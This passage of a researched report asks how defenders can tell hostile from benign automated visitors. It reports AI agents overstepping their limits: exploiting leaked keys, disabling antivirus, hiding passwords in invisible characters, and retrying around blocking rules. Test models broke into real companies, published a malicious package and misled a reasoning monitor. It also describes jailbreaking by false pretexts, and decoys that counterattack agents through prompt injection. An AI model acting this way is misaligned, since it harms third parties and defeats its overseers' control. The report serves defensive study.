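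AnswerIndex first published a figure of 25.2% for GPTBot. It had counted another 715 sites as excluding every crawler because their servers refused to provide robots.txt. It corrected this four days later, since the official standard lets a crawler treat a site as unrestricted if the file is unavailable. Anyone writing a rule against ignoring robots.txt would have to decide whether it covers those 715 sites, because their owners may well have meant to keep crawlers out even though the standard permits crawling.

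The evidence on how often crawlers disobey robots.txt is mixed. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) cites a small test in which seven AI crawlers visited a site. The six that had promised to respect the file all did. The paper also cites less formal reports that crawlers widely ignore it. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) describes research that found moderate compliance among AI crawlers and that some violations came from impostors. GreyNoise has since caught scanners posing as OpenAI and Anthropic crawlers while searching for leaked passwords.

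ChatGPT-User is the program that fetches a web page when someone's question to ChatGPT calls for it. *ChatGPT-User обошёл robots.txt на 54% проверенных страниц* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a report for the Russian technology site iXBT, states that the program ignored robots.txt on 54% of the pages checked on European sites, more often than any other bot in the comparison. OpenAI's explanation, given in its documentation, is that a user's request starts these visits, according to *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* (Southern, 2026).

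A person who asks ChatGPT about a shop's return policy doesn't mean the shop any harm, so ChatGPT's visit to the shop's site isn't hostile under the working definition, even if the site's robots.txt forbids it. A criminal who tests stolen passwords on the public login page is hostile, but may never request a forbidden page. Ignoring robots.txt shows at most that a visitor has gone against the owner's wishes, which is a fair reason to block the visitor.

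Site owners again use identity to decide which crawlers to admit. *Complete Crawler List For AI User-Agents* (Petrosyan, 2026) lists the names of AI crawlers and their official address ranges, so an owner can check whether a visitor calling itself GPTBot really comes from OpenAI. Signed credentials allow a stronger version of the same check.

### Speed and coverage

Legitimate scanners can be faster than abusive ones. Griffioen and colleagues found that institutional scanners were the fastest by far, with about 84% exceeding 1,000 packets per second, against 12% of scanners on home connections. A trigger set at that speed would fire on institutional scanners seven times as often as on those on home connections, even though the latter include many of the devices infected with Mirai, a program that takes over routers and cameras and uses them to scan for more devices to infect.

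Broad coverage, like high speed, is a misleading sign of hostility. By 2024, several well-known organizations were scanning every port across all of IPv4, the older and still dominant address system. A criminal who can exploit one flaw in one product needs to try only the port that product uses. High speed and broad coverage are mostly signs of a well-equipped scanner. A defender could instead trigger defenses against slow, narrow scans, but this would catch the universities, and any criminal could avoid it by scanning faster.

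A crawler that requests a thousand pages a second can make a small site unusable, whether it is run by a search engine, an archive or someone stealing content. The site's owner can limit every visitor to a set number of requests per minute without deciding which visitors are hostile.

### Scanning as an early warning

The best argument for using scans as a trigger comes from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which for years had automatically blocked any address that its rule identified as a scanner. The laboratory told Jung and colleagues that attackers generally took days to weeks to break into one of its machines while the blocking worked, but did so within hours when it failed. This is the laboratory's own account from more than twenty years ago, and nobody ran a controlled comparison. It is plausible, though, because a scanner blocked after trying four addresses learns much less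 than one that tries thousands.

Because blocking is a mild response, mistakes do little harm. A search engine may index the site a few days late, or a university's survey may have a gap in it. The laboratory learned of its wrongful blocks mainly from complaints to the help desk, and could then lift them. Jung and colleagues suggest lifting blocks automatically after a time, and requiring more evidence before blocking crawlers and proxies.

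Slowing a visitor down is milder still. In *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections*, Schechter, Jung and Berger (2004) combined sequential testing with a limit on the rate of new connections to contain worms, which are programs that spread by scanning for machines to infect. The company could also watch a scanner more closely. Its scoring rule might add five points for a scan, so a visitor who scanned the network and then failed several logins would reach the threshold of 20 sooner than one who only forgot a password.

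The threshold random walk identified nearly 14,000 scanners in one day at the Berkeley laboratory. The laboratory's blocking system couldn't handle thousands of new blocks a day. Jung and colleagues presumed that almost all of the scanners were worms. A countermeasure that disabled the scanning machines would have hit thousands of computers in a day, most of them probably belonging to people who didn't know a worm was using their machine to scan.

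## Intrusion attempts as a sign of hostility

Intrusion attempts are better evidence of hostility than port scans. A scan only reveals which services respond. An intrusion attempt can involve logging in with a stolen password or switching off an antivirus program, and few legitimate visitors have a reason to do either. Many companies already run software that looks for such attempts.

### What endpoint rules detect

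Endpoint security software runs on the laptop or server it protects, so it can record events that never appear in network traffic. When a program starts, the software records its name, the command that started it, the user account, and the program that launched it. It also records which files the program opens and which network addresses it contacts. A rule describes a combination of these events, such as a script decrypting the passwords saved in a web browser. When events match a rule, the software either blocks the action or silently records it.

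Many vendors group their rules by MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods. The security company Elastic explains that a tactic is an attacker's goal, "the why", and a technique is an action that serves it. For example, credential access is the tactic of obtaining passwords and other login secrets, and one of its techniques is searching a machine for unprotected passwords. Other tactics include execution (running the attacker's code), persistence (keeping access to a machine), evading defenses, lateral movement (spreading to other machines), and command and control (directing a hijacked machine from outside).

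Endpoint software can observe techniques but not goals. The goal comes from the catalog, which records what past attackers were trying to achieve with each technique. A rule's "credential access" label is therefore an inference about the visitor's purpose. This inference worked well as long as hardly anyone except attackers used these techniques.

### Coding agents that set off the rules

AI coding agents have weakened that assumption. They write and test software on a developer's computer with the developer's permissions, often by running system commands. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examines seven days of records from June 2026 in which the company's rules for Windows machines fired on activity started by agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Of the hits on blocking rules, 56.2% were for credential access and 28.8% for execution. For rules that only record activity,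 the largest categories were evasion (38.5%) and command and control (34.0%).

Sophos describes several of the cases:

| Rule category | What the rule detected | What the agent was doing |
|---|---|---|
| Credential access | A script decrypting saved browser credentials | Automating a browser session |
| Execution | Commands with text formatting that attackers use as a disguise | Writing commands that happened to have similar formatting |
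| Lateral movement and execution | Downloads through built-in Windows tools | Fetching the official Python installer |
| Persistence | A script written to the folder of programs that run at startup | Unclear, possibly setting up a launcher for an application |

In the download case, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, tried to fetch the installer with a built-in tool that attackers often misuse because it is already on the machine. A rule blocked the download, and one second later Codex tried again with a different file destination. Ten minutes later it tried several more variations, which the rule also blocked, and then switched to another built-in tool, which set off a different rule. The rule that blocked the first attempts was categorized as lateral movement, although Codex was only trying to install a programming language.

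Sophos notes that switching methods after a block used to distinguish a live attacker from a simple script. A rule that flagged this behavior would once have been a sensible way to detect live attackers, but benign agents now switch methods routinely because trying alternatives is part of what makes them useful.

These percentages show how the hits were distributed among categories, counted by the number of machines affected, and are not false positive rates. Calculating how often the rules fire on benign agents would also require the number of machines where an agent worked all week without setting off any rule. Sophos also did not establish that every case was benign. Even with a detailed record of the agent's commands, it could not always determine what the agent was trying to do. It calls the browser case "almost certainly benign" and says it could not confirm the purpose of the startup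 script without seeing its contents.

### How many of the alerts were attacks

Fishbein (2026), in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, provides something closer to a measurement of precision. Her employer, Intezer, investigates security alerts for other companies. Of about 16.9 million alerts, about 73,000 were related to AI tools, and their monthly number rose by 685% between February and June 2026. Intezer sorted them into three classes:

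| Class | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 94.1% | The genuine installer for Anthropic's desktop application set off an alarm for ransomware |
| Security risk | 5.8% | An agent copied every password stored on a Mac into a temporary file in order to read one of them |
| Real attack | 0.02% | Phishing emails imitated AI companies |

Roughly 15 alerts were real attacks, and none of those was a break-in by a customer's own agent. Alerts with titles such as "reverse shell from a coding tool", which normally suggest that someone is controlling the machine remotely, came from developers at work or from faulty detections. If every alert about a customer's agent had triggered a countermeasure, none would have hit a hostile agent, as far as Intezer could establish.

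For the noisiest rules, 77% to 99% of alerts were benign. One rule had a benign share of only 37%, but mainly because it fired on agents that developers had launched with permission prompts switched off. Fishbein counts this as a security risk because such an agent will run malicious code without asking for approval. The setting is careless, but it doesn't indicate that anyone meant harm.

Severity ratings were no better as a guide. One rule at one customer produced 55% of the alerts rated "critical" when a coding agent set up its working environment. Intezer's automated system labeled 79.8% of the AI-related alerts benign, while its researchers classed 94.1% as noise. The system had therefore labeled harmless activity as suspicious or malicious in at least 14% of the alerts.

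These figures come from machines where employees had installed the agents themselves, and hostile agents were so rare there that even an excellent rule would have low precision. The company's server faces the open internet and would see a larger share of real attackers. Still, the figures matter for any defense that runs on employees' machines, and they also show that an old check is now much less useful. Fishbein points out that a user who knew nothing about suspicious activity on their machine used to be a sign that an attacker had taken it over. Now it may only mean that the user's agent did something without telling them.

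Real attackers use the same range of techniques. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found activity in all 14 ATT&CK tactics. The study covered only accounts with enough detail to analyze, so it can't show how common each tactic is in attacks generally. But it does rule out dividing the tactics into some that only attackers use and others that only developers' agents use.

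### Routine tasks that led to break-ins

Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, published in March 2026, describes agents that broke through security controls while doing ordinary office tasks, whereas the benign agents discussed so far only appeared to intrude. Irregular, which tests the hacking abilities of AI models, built a network for a fictional business called MegaCorp and gave agents three jobs there. The agents ran on publicly available models, and their standing instructions did not mention security or hacking.

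In one experiment, a lead agent directed an analyst agent that looked up information in a company's internal wiki. A user asked when the chief executive would step down. The answer was only in a document restricted to administrators, and the analyst reported that it had no access. The lead agent demanded that the analyst exploit any vulnerability it could find. The analyst studied the wiki's source code, found a secret key that the programmers had left there, used it to impersonate an administrator, and retrieved the document.

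Another agent downloaded files to a backup server. Someone asked it to fetch a file that was in fact malware, and the antivirus program blocked the download. In one run, the agent searched the server, found an administrator's password in an unrelated script, switched off the antivirus program and completed the download. In the remaining experiment, a malicious user asked two agents to include a password in a social media post. After a filter blocked the post, the agents in some runs disguised the password, in rare cases by encoding it in invisible characters.

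Irregular identifies several conditions that contributed to this. The agents could run almost any command, and their instructions stressed urgency. Error messages drew their attention to obstacles, and pairs of agents sometimes pushed each other to keep trying. The lead agent's instructions also included "Do not take no for an answer!" and a direction to have other agents "creatively work around any obstacles". These instructions did not order the agents to hack the wiki, but they make the result less surprising.

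The report doesn't give the number of runs or name the models, so readers can't tell how often such behavior occurs. Irregular says only that agents took offensive steps "in a meaningful fraction of runs". In most runs of the social media experiment, the agents refused to publish the password, and the backup agent was also likely to stop once the antivirus program blocked the file. Irregular also cites a similar case outside the laboratory, from February 2026, in which a coding agent trying to stop a web server met a password prompt, found another way to gain full control of the machine, and used it without asking.

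The experiments fit the working definition of hostility unevenly. The wiki agents acted without authorization, but nothing suggests that the user who asked about the chief executive meant any harm. The backup agent acted for someone who did mean harm, so its conduct was hostile even though it had no way of knowing that person's intent. If an honest employee had sent the same link, believing the file to be safe, the agent would still have found the password and switched off the protection, and the server's logs would have differed only in the name of the person asking.

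Detection also missed a real intrusion. According to Irregular, the firewall protecting the wiki never reacted to a forged administrator login, because such a login looks like an ordinary one. Detection can therefore miss an unauthorized agent with a valid-looking login while flagging an authorized agent that installs Python.

### Espionage and two kinds of failed test

In three groups of real intrusions, AI agents broke into the systems of outside organizations. These cases allow a comparison of hostile and non-hostile visitors that used similar technology.

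Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a hostile campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude to attack roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the major steps, such as moving from searching for weaknesses to exploiting them.

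Claude is trained to avoid carrying out attacks, so the operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told the model it was helping with defensive tests. They also divided the campaign into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on their own. They mostly used freely available penetration testing tools. Both their actions and their story imitated those of a penetration tester the company might have hired.

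The non-hostile cases include the misdirected hacking exercises that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, whose instructions wrongly said there was no internet access. The test environment belonged to Irregular, the company behind the MegaCorp experiments. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, that it had missed in its first search. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another test, in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions there too.

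The incident that concerned Anthropic most also involved Mythos 5. The model had read that employees of its fictional target would install a certain software package, which did not yet exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. Fifteen real systems installed the package within about an hour. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies checking new packages for malware. One company's scanner leaked its login details, which the model used to enter that company's live database.

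OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face for a comparable purpose, to look for the solutions to their test. According to OpenAI, agents found exposed passwords and access tokens on the internet, then used a specially prepared dataset to run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. They gained control of 41 of the programs that processed datasets, obtained further credentials and downloaded four private collections of source code.

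| | GTG-1002 | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task given to the model | Supposedly defensive security testing | Hacking exercise in a supposed simulation | Hacking exercises in an isolated environment |
| Ways in | Software flaws and stolen credentials | Weak passwords, an exposed debug page, a malicious package | Exposed credentials and a malicious dataset |
| What the agents took | Credentials and internal data | Credentials and company data | Credentials, source code and test solutions |
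| How the purpose became known | Anthropic investigated the accounts using its service | Anthropic searched its own test records | OpenAI matched stolen credentials with Hugging Face |

The models in the espionage campaign and in Anthropic's tests both received a false account of their situation that made an attack seem acceptable. The spies invented theirs to deceive the model, while Anthropic's resulted from a misunderstanding with Irregular. Because of this difference, only the campaign is hostile under the working definition, but the victims never saw the conversations and instructions that would have revealed the difference.

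### What the victims could have observed

The amount of harm would have been a poor guide to hostility. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency and tried to use other people's credentials for payment services because it needed to pay for a phone number to register an email address. Anyone who noticed this would reasonably have suspected theft.

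Attempts to keep access don't settle whether an intruder is hostile either. GTG-1002's agents created a hidden user account in at least one database, and there is evidence that the group handed its access to other teams. But OpenAI's agents also installed a program on Hugging Face's servers that fetched new commands every five seconds, and they created 22 administrator accounts inside OpenAI's own systems. Handing access to another team is a stronger sign of espionage, but the victim might notice only a new visitor using an existing account.

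The intruder's choice of data is a better clue. GTG-1002 looked for information of intelligence value, while OpenAI's agents, according to Elastic, reached no customer content at Hugging Face except solutions to hacking exercises. The agents' searches also contained terms from the test they were trying to solve, so an analyst who recognized the terms could have guessed that a test had gone wrong. Hugging Face noted in its first disclosure that the intruder's software seemed to be based on a security research tool, but this was weak evidence because GTG-1002 used such tools too.

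These clues have practical problems as a trigger. Defenders can see which data an intruder chose only once the intruder has reached it, and a spy could add the name of a well-known test to a few searches. Elastic recommends using such signs as context for an investigation and advises against blocking on them alone. Several other signs on its list, such as repeating an action that has already succeeded, help distinguish AI agents from people, but they don't distinguish agents run by spies from agents that have escaped a test.

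Hugging Face and OpenAI eventually made the connection by comparing records. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had left in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. It had also come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. That name was an identity feature, and it became informative when someone at OpenAI could explain it. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive praised its help with the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face had earlier reported the same intruder to law enforcement, and its record of what the agents did had not changed since.

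The victim of an intrusion normally can't read the model's reasoning, but Anthropic used its own records to test whether doing so would help. A monitor that read the models' written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor's verdict followed that account. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence one piece at a time, judged 79% of it to come from real systems. The model's account was therefore an unreliable guide even to what it could recognize, let alone to whether anyone meant harm.

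### Blocking the action whoever performs it

Sophos has a good reply to much of this. Some rules should keep firing on everyone, because decrypting saved passwords or dumping stored credentials is dangerous even when a helpful agent does it. Ross McKerchar of Sophos develops the point in two articles about the test incidents. *When the "attacker" is an AI agent* says it matters "surprisingly little" whether an AI or a human is behind an attack, and *When AI doesn't know the target is real* adds that the same controls stop both. He is comparing people with machines, but the argument applies equally to spies and misdirected tests, because Hugging Face needed to keep its credentials from being stolen in either case.

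Knowing who is behind suspicious conduct can even give false reassurance about the conduct itself. On June 27, almost two weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face began, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools reported a port scan inside the company's research network. Because staff correctly traced the scan to a hacking test that OpenAI was running, they advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI later established that agents in the test had broken into an internal software server the day before the report and were expanding their access.

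Anthropic got a similar result when it tested its safeguards on the incidents. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught the behavior, although the monitor that relied on the model's reasoning had been misled. Filters that classify actions as dangerous don't depend on knowing what the model believes or what its operators intend.

Such blocking can disrupt legitimate work. The Codex user had to obtain Python some other way, and Hugging Face's investigators had to change models when safeguards rejected their requests. Sophos accepts that it will have to adjust some rules for known agents. But a general exemption for approved agents would be risky because malicious instructions or code can hijack them. Elastic recommends tolerating their unusual but harmless behavior, such as frequent software installations, while still watching for stolen credentials and connections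 to unusual destinations. A hired penetration tester would need a narrower exception, based on what the company has permitted.

The company can therefore decide whether to block an action by asking whether any visitor should be allowed to do it on its server, without knowing what this visitor wants. A decision to block the action does not justify disabling the machine the visitor came from. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents worked partly through an application they had broken into, which a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online. A countermeasure aimed at the apparent source would have hit another victim.

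## Decoys and stop messages as tests of hostility

An apparent intrusion attempt on a real server is hard to interpret because legitimate programs also use the server, sometimes in unusual ways. A decoy removes most legitimate reasons for access. If a company creates an administrator account that no employee uses and no program needs, a person or program that tries to log in to it probably has no good reason to. The defender can record only the login attempt and ignore everything else about who or what made it.

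Mittelsteadt and colleagues devote a chapter to decoys for AI agents, which they call agent honeypots. Ordinary honeypots existed by 1986, when Clifford Stoll used bait to track a West German hacker in the computers of the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Today a decoy can be as small as one fake password or as large as Amazon's MadPot, a network of tens of thousands of sensors that imitate cloud services. Because a honeypot has no legitimate users, Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect it to produce "near-zero false positives".

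### How much a touch shows

The strength of the evidence depends on the share of hostile visitors who touch the decoy divided by the share of benign visitors who do. Suppose the company sets up a fake administrators' page that no link leads to. In a month with 100 hostile and 9,900 benign visitors (again invented), 40 hostile visitors and one benign visitor request it. A hostile visitor is then about 4,000 times as likely as a benign one to request the page, and the trigger is correct 40 of the 41 times it fires, a precision of 98%. The other 60 hostile visitors never find the page and go unnoticed, so Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend decoys only as one layer among several.

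That precision depends almost entirely on only one benign visitor requesting the page. If 1% of benign visitors requested it, there would be 99 of them, and precision would fall to 29%. The company therefore has to be right that benign visitors have no reason to request the page. It can be more confident of this inside its own network than on the open internet, where anyone can visit. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe an attack on the software company Grafana Labs in which the intruder tried several stolen credentials, and one that was a decoy raised the alarm at once.

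Even inside a network, though, contact with a decoy shows only that something is wrong. A company can place a decoy outside the area where its own AI agents are supposed to work. Mittelsteadt and colleagues write that an agent might touch it anyway because an outside attacker has hijacked the agent, a malicious employee has reconfigured it, or it has drifted beyond its task by itself, in which case nobody means any harm. A decoy password would have caught the backup agent in Irregular's experiment whether a criminal or an honest employee had given it the job. Ordinary software can touch decoys too, since a backup program that copies every file also copies the fake ones unless someone exempts it.

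Some of the best evidence that decoys work comes from people who weren't hostile. In the largest study that Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite, all 120 professional red teamers who explored a network containing decoys interacted with them extensively, including those the researchers had warned about the decoys. This result strongly supports using decoys to raise an alarm, but using them as a trigger to disable machines would have been a mistake in all 120 cases, because the red teamers were taking part in an experiment.

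### How Mantis counterattacks

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a system that connects decoys to a counterattack. Mantis relies on prompt injection, which means placing instructions in text that a language model will read so that the model follows them instead of its original task. An agent attacking a server has to read the server's responses to plan its next step, so whoever controls those responses can influence the agent.

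Mantis runs one or more decoy services alongside the real ones, each with a deliberate weakness. When a visitor exploits the weakness, the decoy reports an "activation event", which triggers Mantis to add hidden instructions to the decoy's next response. If a visiting AI agent follows them, it carries out the countermeasure against itself.

Pasquini and colleagues built two countermeasures. The aggressive one gets the agent to open a connection through which the defender can run commands on the agent's machine. The defender could then gather information about the attacker, seize the machine or use it to enter the attacker's network. The milder one, a tarpit, leads the agent into a fake file system with endless folders, so that the operator keeps paying for the language model while the agent explores.

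Mantis waits until the activation event for two reasons. Pasquini and colleagues argue that if a visitor exploits the decoy's weakness, "it is reasonable to assume their malicious intent". They also found that agents were easier to manipulate after making some progress with an attack, but this second reason is unrelated to hostility.

The main tests used three open-source attack agents. All three ran on GPT-4o, and two were also tested on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents attacked three practice machines that the training site HackTheBox rates "very easy", ten times in each setup. A run counted as a win for Mantis if the agent failed to break in and the countermeasure succeeded, which happened in about 95.4% of runs. The agents succeeded in less than 3% of runs with Mantis, compared with 60% to 100% without it, depending on the agent and the machine.

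These were leading models in 2024, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues say it is unclear whether more sophisticated agents will remain vulnerable to such instructions. The more important limitation is that Pasquini and colleagues tested Mantis only against attackers, with no customers' agents, research scanners or other benign visitors. The 95.4% therefore measures how well the counterattack works on attackers and does not measure the false positive rate.

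These attacks, like those Li and colleagues recorded, were on practice machines, so none was hostile by the working definition. One of the three agents was an automated version of PentestGPT, a tool designed to help penetration testers. If the company's hired tester used the same tool, Mantis would presumably work just as well against the tester's laptop.

Two further tests used harder machines, which the strongest agent never broke into even without Mantis. Mantis still diverted it every time. The trigger responds to an attempt on the decoy, whether or not the visitor could have harmed the real server.

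### The web decoy

Mantis's web decoy is a fake login page with a flaw that allows SQL injection, a technique in which a visitor types database commands into a form and the site runs them. The defense activates when a visitor successfully uses the flaw, either to get past the login or to copy the database behind it. A customer who mistypes a password doesn't activate it, so this trigger avoids most of the false positives that a rule about failed logins would produce.

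A decoy that detects SQL injection can also catch benign agents that break in to finish an ordinary job. The security company Truffle Security gave agents simple research tasks on copies of corporate websites. According to its summary, reproduced in Contra's *Protect Your Website*, the agents found and exploited SQL injection flaws when the legitimate way to do the task was broken. Misdirected test agents also use SQL injection. TechRadar's *Anthropic reveals Claude AI model hacked three companies during tests* lists it among the methods Claude used against real companies.

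The decoy's design may make such cases more likely. By default, the page displays a database error, which suggests to an attacker that the form is open to injection. To a benign agent, the same page looks like a broken website, much like those in Truffle Security's experiment. It is not known whether benign agents would exploit this page, but a defender could easily test this by giving some of them a harmless task that leads there.

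### The FTP decoy

The other decoy is a server for FTP (File Transfer Protocol), an old method of moving files between computers. It accepts anonymous logins, and any such login is the activation event. If the first hidden instructions fail, Mantis tries again when the visitor lists the files or downloads one.

Anonymous FTP login was invented for public access. The visitor gives "anonymous" as the username and, by convention, an email address as the password. The 1994 guide *Network Resources for Astronomers* calls sharing files of general interest this way "a very common practice". FTP has declined since then, but Censys' *FTP Exposure Brief* (2026) still counted just under 6 million internet-facing machines running it in April 2026, down from more than 10.1 million in 2024.

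*FTP*, by Springall, Durumeric and Halderman, describes a June 2015 survey in which researchers found 13.8 million FTP servers. Their program tried to log in anonymously to each one unless its welcome message ruled this out. About 1.1 million servers accepted the login, and the program then listed their folders. A Mantis decoy among these servers would have counted the login as one attack and the request for a list of files as another.

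Springall and colleagues conducted their survey about as considerately as possible. They never guessed passwords or exploited flaws to reach private data. They gave their contact address as the password, sent each server at most two requests per second, and obeyed robots.txt files, including 5,900 that closed the whole server to crawlers. They also put up a web page explaining the survey and let owners opt out. Despite these precautions, the survey would have set off any trigger that fires on the login itself.

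Mantis's countermeasures would not have harmed this survey, because the survey's program was ordinary code that couldn't follow instructions written in English, but an AI agent doing the same research today could. One of the 2015 precautions, a limit of 500 requests to any one server, would help the agent in the tarpit. Without such a limit, it might keep listing folders and running up charges until somebody noticed.

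An anonymous login may even be authorized, since a server that accepts one appears to be open to the public. But its owner may not have intended that. Springall and colleagues found that nearly 5% of the open servers seemed to expose sensitive files. They also found that for some types of home and office device, more than 98% of the machines they saw had anonymous access switched on, probably without the owners' understanding it. A visitor can't easily tell whether the owner meant to open the server, and the owner of a decoy did mean to.

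Springall and colleagues also ran eight FTP decoys for three months. They recorded 457 addresses scanning the FTP port, of which 85 actually used FTP and 21 listed folders. Some visitors were clearly attackers, and one tried to install a program for remote control. Others had web pages describing scanning research and machines set up almost exactly like the team's own. Most gave no sign of their intentions. A decoy on the open internet can therefore have benign visitors even though it has no legitimate users.

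Mantis's less demanding trigger, the FTP decoy, was also more effective. In the runs with GPT-4o, the aggressive countermeasure succeeded 88 times out of 90 with the FTP decoy and 80 times out of 90 with the web decoy. Pasquini and colleagues explain that agents often made mistakes in the injection that the web decoy required and sometimes gave up and turned to the real service, whereas an anonymous FTP login is hard to get wrong. They suggest using a more attractive decoy, such as FTP. A defender who looked only at these results would therefore choose the trigger that requires less evidence of hostility.

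For a stricter FTP decoy, the company could put a file containing a fake password on the server and launch the countermeasure only if the visitor tries that password somewhere else. The survey program would not have set this off, because it listed files without downloading them in bulk and never used what it found. Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that fake credentials also help because an intruder can't check whether they are real without using them. But the countermeasure would come later, when the attacker might already be working on the real server.

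### Advertising a weakness

Mantis can also draw agents toward its decoys with hidden text. A server normally sends a short description of its software when a client connects. Mantis can add a note that the service has a particular weakness, formatted to be invisible on a person's screen but still readable by a language model. Pasquini and colleagues want this text to lead attackers to the decoy before they find a real flaw.

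Advertising the decoy can make a visit to it weaker evidence of hostility. An unadvertised hidden page attracts visitors who are searching for hidden pages, whereas an advertised weakness attracts anyone who reads the advertisement, including an agent that checks suppliers' websites for security problems or one whose user has told it to investigate anything unusual. If the advertisement raised the number of hostile visitors who touch the company's fake page from 40 to 80, and the number of benign ones from 1 to 99, the detection rate would double but precision would fall from 98% to 45%. Pasquini and colleagues did not measure how benign visitors responded, so the real effect on precision could be much smaller or larger.

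They did expect some honest people to touch the decoys. One reason they give for hiding the injected instructions is to avoid disrupting human visitors, "whether with honest or malicious intent". Hiding the instructions doesn't protect an honest person's AI agent, because the agent reads the raw text.

Hidden instructions can show whether a visitor is an AI agent. Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, added some to a fake remote-login service and measured how fast visitors answered. According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, by early 2026 the service had recorded more than 21 million connection attempts and 14 possible AI agents, three of which both methods confirmed. Identifying agents is useful for a countermeasure that works only on language models, but it does not establish hostility, because an agent with a legitimate task would give the same answers as a criminal's.

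The most capable criminals may not touch the decoys. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know about Mantis can tell their agents to avoid its decoys or filter out its instructions. Attackers can also run the agent in a sealed environment, so that a defender who takes control of the machine gains little. Ordinary users have much less reason to prepare for a counterattack. As knowledge of the decoys spreads, the agents they catch may increasingly belong to careless or innocent people.

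### Messages meant to stop malicious agents

A website could skip the decoy and put an instruction to stop on its ordinary pages. This countermeasure is mild, because an agent that obeys abandons its task but its machine is unaffected. However, with no separate trigger, every agent that opens the page reads the message, so it is selective only if malicious agents obey and benign ones continue their tasks.

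*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2025) introduces KILLBENCH, a benchmark that measures how well such messages work. The 2026 version has 550 malicious prompts for web agents, covering eight kinds of misuse such as harassment, collecting personal data and scanning websites for weaknesses. The prompts use ten known ways of talking a model out of refusing. The benchmark also includes 250 benign tasks. The message appears on the second page each agent opens, so the results measure whether agents obey a message they have seen, but not whether they would come across it on a real site.

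Lee and colleagues compared four types of message:

- a handwritten command telling the agent to stop
- a legal notice that cites computer misuse laws and reserves the site for human visitors
- AutoGuard, a message that an automated search selected because it halted malicious agents most reliably
- GCG, a meaningless-looking string of characters that another automated method had optimized to make a small model refuse

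On malicious tasks, the best results were striking. AutoGuard stopped 98% of the runs that reached it when the agent used the model Grok 4.3 and could see images of the page. For GPT-5.2, Lee and colleagues also measured what the messages did to benign agents:

| Message | Benign tasks completed | Malicious tasks halted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.66% | |
| Handwritten command | 0.80% | 52.90% |
| Legal notice | 1.60% | 31.88% |
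| AutoGuard | 22.00% | 49.96% |
| GCG | 48.39% | 6.12% |

Benign agents completed about two tasks in 250 when the page contained the handwritten command. Lee and colleagues call such a result a denial-of-service, the usual term for an attack that makes a site unusable. The GCG message interfered least with benign agents, but it still lowered their completion rate by 30 percentage points and stopped hardly any agents on malicious tasks.

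The halt rates in the table average three kinds of agent, one of which had instructions to ignore messages of this sort. They also count runs that GPT-5.2 refused before it saw the message as not halted by it. It is fairer to look at the ordinary text-based agent, leave out those early refusals, and compare the result with the share of successful benign work that each message destroyed:

| Message | Malicious runs halted, of those that reached it | Benign successes lost |
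|---|---|---|
| Handwritten command | 97% | 99% |
| Legal notice | 73% | 98% |
| AutoGuard | 83% | 72% |
| GCG | 11% | 38% |

Only AutoGuard affected malicious agents more often than benign ones, by about 11 percentage points. A device that stopped agents at random would have a gap of zero. The two columns don't measure quite the same thing, because a benign agent can also fail when a message confuses it without stopping it. Lee and colleagues ran each test once and, to save money, tested benign agents only on GPT-5.2. Still, the error would have to be very large to make any of these messages look selective.

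### Why stronger messages hit benign agents harder

The handwritten command works because the model treats text on a web page as an order. A model that follows such an order while collecting personal data will also follow it while looking up a delivery date, since the order doesn't depend on the task. A more forceful command therefore stops more malicious agents and more benign ones. GCG has little effect on malicious agents and disrupts benign ones less than the handwritten command does.

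The legal notice bans all automated visitors, not only hostile ones, so a benign agent that leaves is doing what the site's owner asked. Some owners may want that, but a test of hostility has to let some agents stay.

AutoGuard was a partial exception, which Lee and colleagues attribute to how they found it. One model proposed messages, agents with malicious tasks tried to work despite them, and another model scored the outcome. A selection procedure then chose the best of 100 candidates. According to Lee and colleagues, this favored wording that leads a model to conclude that its own task is illegitimate, which should happen more often when the task really is illegitimate. However, the search did not reward messages for sparing benign agents, and the chosen message is worded to apply whatever the user wants. More than a fifth of benign tasks still succeeded, which is surprising given that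 wording.

Stop messages also tend to stop the wrong agents, because they work best on obedient ones. When GPT-5.2 was told to ignore stop messages, the share of all malicious runs halted fell from 72% to 14% for the handwritten command and from 63% to 13% for AutoGuard. On a model with its safety training removed, the legal notice halted 0.16%. A criminal can add such an instruction or choose such a model, but the company's customers have no reason to do either, so the messages would still stop their agents.

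### What a task-conditional message would need

Lee and colleagues conclude that a usable message must depend on what the agent is trying to do. For example, it could state that agents collecting other customers' personal data must stop and all others may continue. They also propose including benign tasks in the automated search and penalizing any message that disrupts them.

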